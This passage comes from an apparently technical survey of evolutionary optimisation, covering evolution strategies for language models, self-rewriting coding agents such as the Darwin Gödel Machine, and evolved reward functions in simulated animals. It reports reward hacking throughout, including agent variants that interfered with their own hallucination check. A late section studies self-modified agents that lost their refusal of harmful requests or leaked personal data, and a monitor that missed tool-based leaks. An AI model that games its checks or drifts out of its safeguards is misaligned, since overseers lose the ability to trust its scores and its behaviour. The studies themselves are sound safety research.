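Recent projects combine several of these precautions. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) evolves small wheeled robots that can signal to each other. The researchers checked each part of the simulated robot before using it, and they scored the robots only on the time they spent over food. A bonus for signalling might have guided the search, but it would also have made signalling part of the goal, and the researchers wanted to know whether signalling would emerge by itself.

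Even so, researchers still discover many gaps only after the search has found them. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026), a language model guided a search for better solar panel structures. The first high-scoring designs included disconnected tiers that floated in the air, and others exploited the coarse steps of the optics simulator. A human expert and a coding agent examined the designs, patched the score or the simulator, and ran the search again, repeating this until the exploits were under control. (A later section describes coding agents that interfered with their own scores.)

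Fixing a gap doesn't change the agents that have already evolved to exploit it. Suppose an error in the berry field gave foragers energy for touching a fence, and their inherited reward function evolved a positive weight on touching fences. If the experimenter then fixed the error and moved the fences, the foragers would still learn new routes to them.

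## Evolution strategies for neural networks, from Atari players to language models

The Q\*bert player in the previous section inherited a policy, since its genome was the list of its network's connection weights. An evolution strategy (ES) trained it, and since 2025 researchers have used the same method on language models with billions of weights. They disagree about whether ES works better than reinforcement learning (RL), whether it exploits faulty scores less, and how much it damages abilities the score doesn't measure.

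### One step by hand

At each step, an ES of this kind scores *N* noisy copies of its current parameters, θ. In the version that Qiu and colleagues use, the new parameters are

θ′ = θ + α × (1/*N*) × (*Z*₁ε₁ + *Z*₂ε₂ + … + *Z*ₙεₙ)

Here α is the step size, and εᵢ is the noise for copy *i*, with one number drawn from a bell curve for each parameter. Copy *i* has the parameters θ + σεᵢ, where σ sets the strength of the noise. *Z*ᵢ is the copy's normalised score, which is the difference between its score and the average of all *N* scores, divided by the standard deviation of those scores.

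Suppose a controller has two parameters, currently 2 and 3, and scores 98. With σ = 1 and four noise vectors in round numbers, one step might look like this:

| Noise | Parameters of the copy | Score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 4) | 90 | 1.34 |
| (1, −1) | (3, 2) | 82 | 0.45 |
| (−1, 1) | (1, 4) | 74 | −0.45 |
| (−1, −1) | (1, 2) | 66 | −1.34 |

If α is 0.5, the first parameter changes by 0.5 × (1.34 + 0.45 + 0.45 + 1.34) / 4 = 0.45. The second changes by 0.5 × (1.34 − 0.45 − 0.45 + 1.34) / 4 = 0.22. The two bad copies contribute as much as the two good ones, because their negative scores reverse the direction of their noise.

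The new parameters, 2.45 and 3.22, raise the controller's score from 98 to 99.97. The scores in this example come from the formula 100 − 10 × [(*x* − 2.4)² + (*y* − 3.2)²], which the algorithm has no access to. All four copies scored worse than the original, but their combined results moved the parameters in the right direction. A genetic algorithm that replaced the original with the best copy would have lowered the score to 90.

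### Sending seeds instead of weights

For a model with 8 billion parameters, each noise vector contains 8 billion numbers, or about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. Machines that share the work don't have to send these vectors to one another, because a random number generator always produces the same sequence from the same seed. Each machine needs only the seed and the score of every copy to recreate all the noise and calculate the same update as the others. In RL, by contrast, the machines usually have to exchange gradients, which contain a number for every parameter.

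Qiu and colleagues also use the seeds to save memory. Their program adds noise to the model one layer at a time, scores the result, then generates the same noise again and subtracts it, so it never has to store a second model.

Shared seeds made the method's first large-scale success possible. In 2017, Salimans and colleagues ran an ES on more than a thousand processor cores and took ten minutes to train a simulated humanoid to walk. An hour of training gave competitive results on most Atari games. Later that year, Felipe Such and colleagues at Uber used a simple genetic algorithm to evolve Atari-playing networks with over four million weights. These results revived interest in neuroevolution, the evolution of neural networks, but most researchers still doubted that it could work for networks a thousand times larger.

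### Thirty copies of a language model

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned seven language models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, meaning that they trained existing models further on a particular task. They used only 30 copies per step. By their account, earlier work had used 10,000 or more for much smaller networks. (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, put the largest population of Salimans and colleagues at 1,440, which is still 48 times as many.)

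The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues compared the ES with two RL methods, PPO and GRPO. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and limits how far each update can change the policy. GRPO omits the second network and has the model write a group of answers to each prompt, then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

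With the same number of scored answers, the ES improved accuracy more than PPO and GRPO on every model. It used the same settings for every model, whereas some of the RL baselines were tuned to each one. One run still needed about three million answers (30 copies each answering 200 problems at each of 500 steps). The ES also raised a 3-billion-parameter model from 2.5% to 69.5% on small Sudoku puzzles. On standard maths benchmarks, it was roughly level with strong published RL models. However, Qiu and colleagues chose which versions of their model to report partly by their scores on those benchmarks, a common practice that makes the result look better than it is.

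Surprisingly, 30 scores are enough to guide billions of parameters. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ES can improve a model even when almost none of the copies beat the original. When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on Sudoku, the share of copies that did so fell to about zero partway through, yet the original kept improving.

The two-parameter example works the same way. All four copies were equally far from the original, so overshooting lowered their scores by similar amounts, and the remaining differences showed which direction to move. With billions of parameters, random noise vectors all have almost the same length, so the copies are about equally far from the original without being placed deliberately.

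Dailey and colleagues checked this by testing 300 noise directions at several strengths. Directions that did relatively well with weak noise also tended to do so with strong noise, even when every strongly perturbed copy was worse than the original. Training with weak noise produced more copies that beat the original but made much less progress, apparently because the differences in score were too small to measure reliably. Moving only towards the best of the 30 copies also led to improvement, but less than using the weighted average of all 30.

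The update is nevertheless very inefficient. In a simplified model by Dailey and colleagues, each step moves the parameters a distance α in the useful direction and about α√(*d*/*N*) sideways, where *d* is the number of parameters and *N* is the number of copies. With 4 billion parameters and 30 copies, the sideways movement is more than 11,000 times as long as the useful movement. Training can succeed only because most sideways directions hardly affect the task.

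### Cheaper noise

Ordinary ES noise is slow on graphics processors because each copy of the network has its own weights and needs its own large multiplications. Sarkar and colleagues replaced it with low-rank noise. In a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights, a full noise matrix has about 16.8 million random numbers. The rank-one version draws two lists of 4,096 random numbers and multiplies every entry in one by every entry in the other, so it needs only 8,192 random numbers to fill the matrix.

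The processor can then do the large multiplication by the original weights for all the copies together and add a small correction for each. With large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster. The update can still be more complex than these simple patterns, because it averages the noise from many copies. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, later calculated that, for small perturbations, the shortcut adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance at a width of 4,096. They also developed a variant that scores one copy per noise direction instead of two. Given the same amount of time, it beat the original in 11 of 14 settings, with models of up to 14 billion parameters, and was never significantly worse.

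Noise that takes little compute also makes very large populations possible. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch with up to 1,048,576 copies per step. The model predicted text slightly better than a conventionally trained one that saw the same amount of data per step, but the largest run took around 180 times as many GPU-hours.

### Who wins at Countdown

Other groups have repeated the comparison with GRPO and do not always find the ES ahead. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the ES code of Qiu and colleagues on two small models. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained two somewhat larger ones. Their results on Countdown, with those of Sarkar and colleagues, were:

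| Study | Model | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues | RWKV-7, 1.5 billion | 35% | 23% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | 75.1% (100 steps), 78.6% (300 steps) | 74.5% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 37.4% (100 steps) | 37.8% |

Abdi and colleagues also tested three sets of maths problems. GRPO scored higher in seven of their eight comparisons, mostly by three or four percentage points. On the Llama model, though, it led by 22 points on Countdown and by only 0.3 on one of the maths sets.

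The choice of GRPO baseline probably explains part of the disagreement. Abdi and colleagues suggest this, along with differences in settings and in how each group measured accuracy. They report the best validation accuracy at any point, whereas Qiu and colleagues tested the ES on separate problems after a fixed 500 steps. The software library alone can't be the reason, since the latest version of Qiu and colleagues' paper includes GRPO from the same library and the ES still outperforms it. But GRPO ran there with default settings and a learning rate of one millionth, while Hoy and colleagues tried four learning rates and chose one ten times higher.

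The studies also hold different things equal. Qiu and colleagues matched the number of scored answers, but under Hoy and colleagues' settings, 100 steps of the ES required 600,000 answers, while GRPO used about 32,000. Sarkar and colleagues matched hardware and time. Their RWKV model uses little memory per answer, so the ES could generate 1,024 answers at once on a single processor, while GRPO could generate only 64. On Qwen models, which have the more usual transformer design, Sarkar and colleagues found the two methods about equal.

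Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared ES and GRPO using the same amount of computation and found that the better method depends on how many attempts the model gets. GRPO improved average accuracy more with a single attempt per problem, but ES did better when one correct answer among 16 or 32 attempts was enough. After training on an easier set of maths problems, GRPO models did worse than the original model on both multiple-attempt measures in 15 of 18 comparisons. Ba and colleagues think that GRPO concentrates on a few ways of answering, so extra attempts add little. They also cite concurrent work that found a similar advantage for ES. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) also compares ES and GRPO models on repeated attempts at maths problems.

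### Does an evolution strategy exploit its score less?

Qiu and colleagues make a stronger claim, that an ES is inherently less prone to fitness exploitation, which language-model researchers usually call reward hacking. Their evidence is an experiment in which they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer briefly. The reward was

*R* = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

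measured in characters. There were only two training prompts. One was 3 + 5, with the answer 8, and the other asked whether penguins can fly. The reward ignores content, so "7" earns as much as "8", and so does any single meaningless symbol. Qiu and colleagues tested the trained models on eight other short questions, such as the capital of France, with 20 answers to each. They did four runs of each setting, with different random seeds.

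GRPO can include a penalty for drifting from the original model's answers. With the penalty weight at 0 or 0.01, the trained models sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. Higher weights prevented this, but a good weight has to be searched for. The ES had no penalty, and its models never produced nonsense. Their average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.889 or 0.919 depending on the setting, and varied little from run to run. GRPO reached 0.911 with a penalty weight of 0.0167. At the two lowest weights it averaged about 0.87, not counting the models that had exploited the reward.

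Qiu and colleagues propose that the ES was protected because it rewards a neighbourhood of solutions. It scores only noisy copies, so what it tries to raise is the average score around the current parameters:

*F*σ(θ) = average of *F*(θ + σε) over the random noise ε

Suppose one set of parameters scores 100 but its neighbours average 20, while another scores 80 and its neighbours average 75. An ES favours the second. If exploits tend to be isolated peaks, an ES will usually miss them.

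Nobody has shown that exploits occupy only narrow areas, though. Qiu and colleagues did not add noise to the models that wrote nonsense and check whether the reward collapsed. In earlier experiments, some unintended solutions covered a wide area. Sims's towers would still have fallen over if every block had been slightly longer or shorter, and the robots that spun their way to a light did so over a very large range of settings. Averaging over neighbours does not protect against such wide exploits. An ES also failed to eliminate the Q\*bert bug, although the network triggered it only some of the time.

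The results of Dailey and colleagues complicate the explanation further. By the end of their Sudoku training, copies of the model with the usual amount of noise added scored far below the model at the centre. An ES can evidently reach a solution that is much better than its neighbours.

Qiu and colleagues offer a second explanation. GRPO chooses each word or symbol with some randomness, which gives it many chances to find a symbol that increases its reward. An ES draws its noise once per copy of the model, and that copy's whole answer follows from it. This could be the real reason, or both could contribute, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

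The experiment was also small, with eight ES runs reported across two settings, all of them clean. A method that exploited the reward in a quarter of its runs would still have a 10% chance of producing eight clean ones. All eight runs involved the same model, two training prompts and one obvious gap in the reward. The experiment shows that GRPO without a sufficient penalty can fail where an ES succeeds, but not how an ES would behave if, say, a coding model could raise its score by altering the tests.

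### Abilities the score leaves out

Qiu and colleagues argue that because an ES is less prone to reward hacking, it is less likely to remove a model's ethical guardrails. In the brevity experiment, their ES models stayed closer to the original model's answers than GRPO models with similar rewards did. But Abdi and colleagues found that an ES can erode abilities a model already had. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage. The ES had nearly reached its best Countdown accuracy after 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its peak. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 steps, the ES had moved the weights roughly a thousand times as far as GRPO had.

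HellaSwag is only one test, but Hoy and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different model and more tasks. They trained the model on Countdown, maths, chemistry and reading comprehension in turn. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 3.7 points with the ES and rose by 0.8 with GRPO. GRPO's stability can't be due to its penalty for drifting, because they had switched that off. On a test of following instructions, however, the ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

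Their explanation is that most of the ES's movement is a random walk. In directions that don't affect the score, the noise never cancels out completely, and after *T* steps the expected squared distance from the starting point is

distance² = α² × *T* × *d* / *N*

With their settings (α = 0.00075, 4 billion parameters and 30 copies), this predicts a distance of about 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. They measured 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO had moved only 1.0 and 1.8 after the same numbers of steps, and in an almost unrelated direction. Models partway between the two solutions worked about as well as either, which suggests that most of the difference between them doesn't affect performance on the tasks.

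Countdown scores don't depend on whether a model can continue a story, so nothing in the training protects that ability. The forager's aversion to blue berries could change in the same way in a field without them. Hoy and colleagues also moved the model in purely random directions. Its general abilities declined much as they did along the ES's path, so the random part of the ES's movement could be enough to cause the forgetting.

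This also helps reconcile these results with the brevity experiment, where Qiu and colleagues measured change on short questions similar to the training prompts. Hoy and colleagues likewise found that training on Countdown changed the model's Countdown answers slightly less with the ES than with GRPO. Over the whole sequence of tasks, though, the average change on the other tasks was 53% of the change on the trained task for the ES, compared with 23% for GRPO. These ratios varied a lot among the three runs.

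Ba and colleagues dispute that moving the weights far must cause forgetting. They found that all of the ES's gains came from a small share of the weight changes, the larger ones. With suitable settings, their models largely kept their other abilities. They attribute the earlier results to overfitting on small training sets, and both Abdi and colleagues and Hoy and colleagues trained on only 200 examples per task. But Hoy and colleagues saw no overfitting when they trained on each task separately, even after 300 steps. Long training on few examples both moves the weights further and raises the risk of overfitting, so an experiment would have to vary distance and overfitting independently to show which causes the forgetting.

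In Hoy and colleagues' sequence of tasks, training for 300 steps per task caused sharp losses on earlier tasks, while 100 steps kept the Qwen model fairly stable. Even 100 steps were too many for the Llama model in its single run. Its Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% as it learned the other three tasks, whereas with GRPO it rose from 37.8% to 40.3%. By the random-walk formula, stopping at 200 steps instead of 500 shortens the distance by 37%. Using four times as many copies halves the distance, but each step then takes four times as much computation.

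## Coding agents that evolve by rewriting their own programs

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program around it. The program describes the task, gives the model tools for reading and editing files, and determines what happens after each reply. The evolution strategies in the previous section changed a model's weights. Since 2025, several systems have kept the weights fixed and evolved the surrounding program, with the agent itself writing the changes.

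The main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible for realistic programs, so the DGM tests each rewrite on programming tasks.

### One generation of the Darwin Gödel Machine

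The genome is the agent's Python code, which includes its tools, its prompts and the order of its steps. Offspring inherit this code with changes, while the language model stays the same. The first agent had only two tools. One ran commands, and the other could display or overwrite a whole file but not edit individual lines.

Every agent that can still edit code joins an archive and remains there. The DGM picks parents from the archive at random, in proportion to a weight

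*w* = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

where *a* is the share of tasks the agent solves and *n* is the number of its working children. The first factor favours high scorers, and the second favours agents with few children. For an archive of three agents, the formula gives:

| Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of being the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
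| 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

The second agent is the most likely to be chosen as a parent, although the first scores higher. Even the worst agent can still be chosen. Unlike in MAP-Elites, a new agent never replaces an old one.

A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a software engineer. The parent carries out the request on its own code, and the result is the child. Since this is a coding task, an agent that is better at coding should also produce better children.

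The child first attempts 10 tasks to test whether it can still edit code. About half of the children in the main run could. Those that pass attempt 50 more, and the most promising ones another 140. Testing in stages saves money. Running 60 tasks costs about $350, so testing 80 agents on all 200 tasks would have cost about $93,000. But using fewer tasks makes selection noisier. On 60 tasks, the score of an agent with a true success rate of 40% typically varies by about six percentage points either way.

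### Gains on two coding benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems reported in Python projects, and it checks solutions with tests that the agent never sees. Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the agents in both experiments. It also powered them when they were tested on SWE-bench, while the smaller o3-mini powered them on Polyglot.

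| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The best SWE-bench agent was about as good as the best open-source agent that people had designed and others had checked. Its tools could display selected lines and replace specific text. It also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

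Without an archive, one bad rewrite hampered every later version. Always building on the highest-scoring agent avoided this, but still scored about ten points lower on SWE-bench than the full method. The full method's best agent had two rewrites in its lineage that lowered the score, and a search that always built on the highest scorer could have abandoned that lineage.

A version in which the starting agent wrote every change tests whether self-modification matters. Its scores rose early and then levelled off, and only 32.5% of the children could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full version. This fits the idea that agents that are better at coding are also better at rewriting agents' programs.

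The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, though. The SWE-bench result comes from a single run, which took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000 each. Nobody tested either of them with the larger budget. On Polyglot, the gap between 38% and 28% is five tasks out of 50. Three runs of the full version averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its score was not a fluke, but the other versions may vary more.

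Selection also inflated the Polyglot gain, because an agent that comes first on 50 tasks was probably somewhat lucky on them. On the complete benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7% of the tasks, up from 14.2% for the starting agent.

### Did the improvements carry over?

An agent could improve its score by adapting to one model's quirks or to one set of tasks. The risk was real here because o1 saw the hidden tests when it diagnosed a failure. Zhang and colleagues looked through the logs and the changed code for signs that agents had memorised solutions, and found none. They also tested the evolved agents under new conditions:

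| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Model during the test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

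The SWE-bench agent's improvements were clearly general, since it gained more with a newer model than with the original one. The Polyglot agent gained little from a change of model, perhaps because many of its improvements made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models did not share. But its skills carried over between programming languages. An agent evolved only on Python exercises did about as well in other languages as one evolved on exercises in all the languages.

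### Successors up to late 2026

Both benchmarks are now old, and Zhang and colleagues already thought in 2025 that models had probably seen SWE-bench problems in training. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (October 2026) lists later results. A system by Liu and colleagues, using the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved 78.3% of a 60-task subset of SWE-bench and 93.3% of Polyglot. We can't tell from such figures how much the evolutionary method has improved, because the models inside the agents have improved too.

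The DGM evaluates a parent by its own score, which is misleading if a mediocre agent has excellent descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore evaluates an agent by the results of all its descendants. It reached 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another system, Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task.

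In the DGM, people wrote the step that turns a failure into a request for improvement, and agents could not alter it. *Hyperagents* (2026) moves this step into the editable program, so an agent can also change how it improves itself. Other work tries to reduce the resources needed for testing. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* scores code edits before they run, and *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) aims to do without evaluation.

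### When a language model proposes the mutations

Joel Lehman and others had already used language models trained on code as mutation operators in Evolution through Large Models, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes. Ordinary mutation doesn't take into account why a parent failed. Changing a few random characters in a long Python program will usually break it, and Koza's genetic programming avoided this only by swapping whole branches of a tree. A language model can use an error message to infer a likely cause and rewrite forty lines consistently. This is why the DGM improved so much with only 80 children, while the maze robots needed tens of thousands.

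The drawback of informed proposals is that a language model keeps making similar kinds of change, whereas random bit flips will eventually produce every possible string. If the model proposes a certain useful tool once in 1,000 attempts, a run of 80 children has only an 8% chance of including it. An archive does not solve this, because it can only preserve variety that the model has produced.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined these habits in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* by recording 121 runs of 100 iterations each, with four evolutionary systems, five language models and 16 tasks from mathematics and competitive programming. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage. Half of these lines came back within about five iterations. The share of added lines that had previously been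 deleted grew over the course of 118 of the 121 runs.

Some of this repetition is harmless, because undoing a bad change restores old lines, and short lines such as a closing bracket recur in any program. The study also did not compare the models with random mutation or directly measure how much variety was missing from the models' changes. But the same pattern appeared with all five models and all four systems, so it isn't peculiar to one model.

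The models also adjusted numerical settings more often than they made any other kind of edit, although new algorithmic structure, greater efficiency and the use of outside software libraries were more likely to raise the score. Pelleriti and colleagues took 15 programs from the middle of mathematics runs and tuned their settings with a standard numerical method. With only 24 evaluations per program, 13 of the 15 matched or beat the best score from their entire run. Language models are not especially good at such tuning. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists limited numerical precision and difficulty with many variables among their weaknesses.

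In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe a Google DeepMind system. To keep its proposals varied, it combines a faster and a stronger Gemini model, varies the wording of its prompts at random, and stores programs in a database inspired by MAP-Elites and island models. AlphaEvolve evolves solutions to a user's problem, whereas the DGM evolves the agent that writes the changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method of its kind, which was 56 years old. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced that Google had made it generally available to its cloud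 customers in July 2026.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) evolves only a system's prompts. A language model reads what happened on a few tasks, including any error messages, and rewrites one prompt. Candidates that do best on at least one task can become parents, unless another candidate does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. With this rule, GEPA raised the average score on four benchmarks by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the best candidate was always the parent. Like the DGM's results, this suggests that even informed mutation benefits from a varied choice of parents. On six benchmarks, GEPA gained 9.6 points with at most about 7,000 trial runs per benchmark, while the RL method GRPO gained 3.7 points with 24,000. GRPO did better only on a set of competition maths problems.

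### Whether safety behaviour survives self-modification

In a separate DGM experiment on reducing hallucination, some variants raised their score by interfering with the check. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour in the agents they evolved on coding tasks. But those benchmarks did not test whether an agent would still refuse a dangerous request, and selection on coding scores does nothing to preserve that refusal.

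Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how often a coding agent refused to write harmful software before and after it had changed itself. The agent, built on the 480-billion-parameter model Qwen3-Coder, worked through SWE-bench for three rounds. After each round, it saved a summary of useful strategies from its past attempts in its memory. It refused 99.4% of the harmful requests without this memory and 54.4% with it. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

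The weights had not changed, so the model presumably retained what it had learned about refusing. The text that the agent had accumulated changed how much this learning affected its behaviour. But the comparison can't show that the content of the strategies caused the change, because any long set of coding instructions might have made the model treat a harmful request as an ordinary programming task. A control with human-written instructions of the same length would help to separate the two explanations.

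Shao and colleagues also gave seven models records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of 40 test cases, leading models repeated actions that had earned good feedback before, such as offering refunds nobody had requested, even when this harmed the customer or the company. The researchers wrote the records themselves, so the experiment shows how agents use a misleading memory but not how often they would build one up.

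Self-training, which does change the weights, had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues compared models before and after training on tasks the models had created themselves, and every model's safety scores fell. In a 200-step training run with tests every 10 steps, the decline was gradual, so a single early check would have missed most of it.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) used more recent models and ordinary office and household tasks. Its agents were personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. Each agent first worked through five tasks, during which it could rewrite one part of itself: its standing instructions, its way of handling memory, or its tools. These tasks contained no requests for unsafe behaviour. The researchers then switched off self-modification and gave the agent five more tasks that it could complete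 either safely or unsafely, for example by revealing more personal data than necessary. An agent that had never modified itself attempted the same five tasks.

The experiment used three models (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna) and 48 such sequences, for a total of 720 tests. The modified agents behaved unsafely in 316 tests (44%), and the unmodified agents in none. The modified agents also completed more tasks, 47% against 36%.

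The zero results from the study's design. Das and colleagues started from tests that the unmodified agent had passed safely, then revised the wording up to five times to find versions that only the modified agent would fail. This search shows that such failures exist, but not how common they are. A fairer comparison counts every version tried. Modified agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and unmodified agents failed 833 (24%). Even that gap may be too wide, because the starting tests favoured the unmodified agent. In 242 cases, only the unmodified agent failed, so self-modification sometimes made behaviour safer.

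The failures often began as sensible shortcuts. An agent that had combined records from several sources for one task might make this a rule for all future tasks. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. Changes to tools led to unsafe behaviour in 56% of the selected tests, compared with 39% for changes to instructions and 37% for changes to memory.

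Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning before the agent answers. On Kimi K2.5, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught 90% of the failures from rewritten instructions but only 55% of those from rewritten tools, because a faulty tool can leak data while the agent's reasoning looks harmless.

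## Evolving reward functions in simulated animals

Nearly all the agents described so far inherited their behaviour as moves, network weights or program code. Since the early 1990s, a smaller group of researchers has evolved simulated animals that, like the third forager in the berry field, inherit a reward function and have to learn how to get the rewards.

### Goals fixed at birth

In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) gave each simulated animal two neural networks. The action network chose the next move on a grid with food, predators and hiding places. The evaluation network turned what the animal sensed, including its own energy, into a single number for how good its situation was. The genome fixed the evaluation network for life but set only the starting weights of the action network, which learning then changed.

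Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, describe how the two networks worked together. After each move, the animal compared its new evaluation with the previous one. If the evaluation had risen, say from 0.4 to 0.6, learning made that move more likely in similar situations, and if it had fallen, less likely. An animal would therefore learn to approach whatever its evaluation network scored highly, whether food or predators, and one that learned to approach predators would probably die young.

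The animals died if they ran out of energy or met a predator, and they could reproduce once they had stored enough energy. No experimenter scored them. Populations that both evolved and learned took the longest to die out. Those that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner.

The original study reported few of its settings and no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and ran each version 4,000 times, for at most 2,000 steps. They also tried controllers made of short lists of adjustable rules. The populations survived for the following average number of steps:

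| Version | Neural networks | Lists of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Neither (fixed weights) | 905 | not tested |

The order of the first three rows matches the original result. But animals that moved at random lasted 864 steps, longer than animals whose neural networks only evolved. Two thousand steps is little time for evolution, whereas Ackley and Littman followed some populations for more than three million. The rebuilt world therefore shows how populations survive early on, but not what happens to inherited goals in the long run.

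Learning helped a lot even though nobody had selected the goals it served. A likely reason is that a population lasts as long as its longest-lived members, so a few animals that happen to be born with useful goals can keep it going.

### The Baldwin effect

Learning can also change what later generations inherit, even if parents can't pass on what they learned. In the Baldwin effect, proposed by James Mark Baldwin in 1896, animals that can learn a useful behaviour survive, which gives their descendants time to evolve genes that produce it from birth.

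Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated it in 1987 with a very simple model. Each genome had 20 genes, one for each connection in a network, and each gene was 1 (present), 0 (absent) or ? (open to learning). Only one of the 2²⁰ possible settings, about a million, was useful. An individual got 1,000 attempts to find it by guessing its open connections at random, and the sooner it succeeded, the higher its fitness.

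Suppose all the fixed genes are correct. An individual with five open connections needs 32 guesses on average. With ten, it has a 62% chance of succeeding within 1,000 guesses, and with 15, a 3% chance. Each additional correct gene therefore raises fitness, whereas without learning, a genome with 19 correct genes would score no better than one with none. In Hinton and Nowlan's experiments, individuals with all 20 connections correctly fixed evolved only when they could learn.

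Downing's *Development and the Baldwin Effect* divides the effect into two parts. Learning first makes a good solution easier for evolution to find, and behaviour that animals used to learn then gradually becomes innate. The second part requires that small changes in behaviour correspond to small changes in the genome. This is true by design in Hinton and Nowlan's model but only very roughly true in nature, where a long process of development lies between genes and behaviour. Mitchell and Forrest point out that learning can also be too good for the second part to happen, because if every animal picks up the behaviour quickly, selection does little to favour those born with it.

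Ackley and Littman saw signs of the Baldwin effect in the genes for approaching food. In early generations, the genes that made agents value being near food were much the same throughout the population, while the genes for the initial action network varied. Later, the action genes became much the same and newborns approached food by instinct, while the genes for valuing food began to vary.

So the inherited goal became less important once the behaviour that animals had learned from it was innate. Ackley and Littman used the term "shielding" for a related effect, in which good instincts can protect a bad evaluation network from selection. The protection is presumably incomplete, because an animal that dislikes food keeps learning to avoid it and may eventually lose its instinct. But if it has offspring before that happens, selection will do little to correct the goal. A population could then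 behave well for many generations while its values deteriorated, and the damage would show only if the animals began to live longer or had to learn something new.

Mitchell and Forrest cautioned that nobody had fully analysed the effect in this model or measured its strength. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also leave the effect and shielding to future experiments with longer runs.

### When accurate motives evolve

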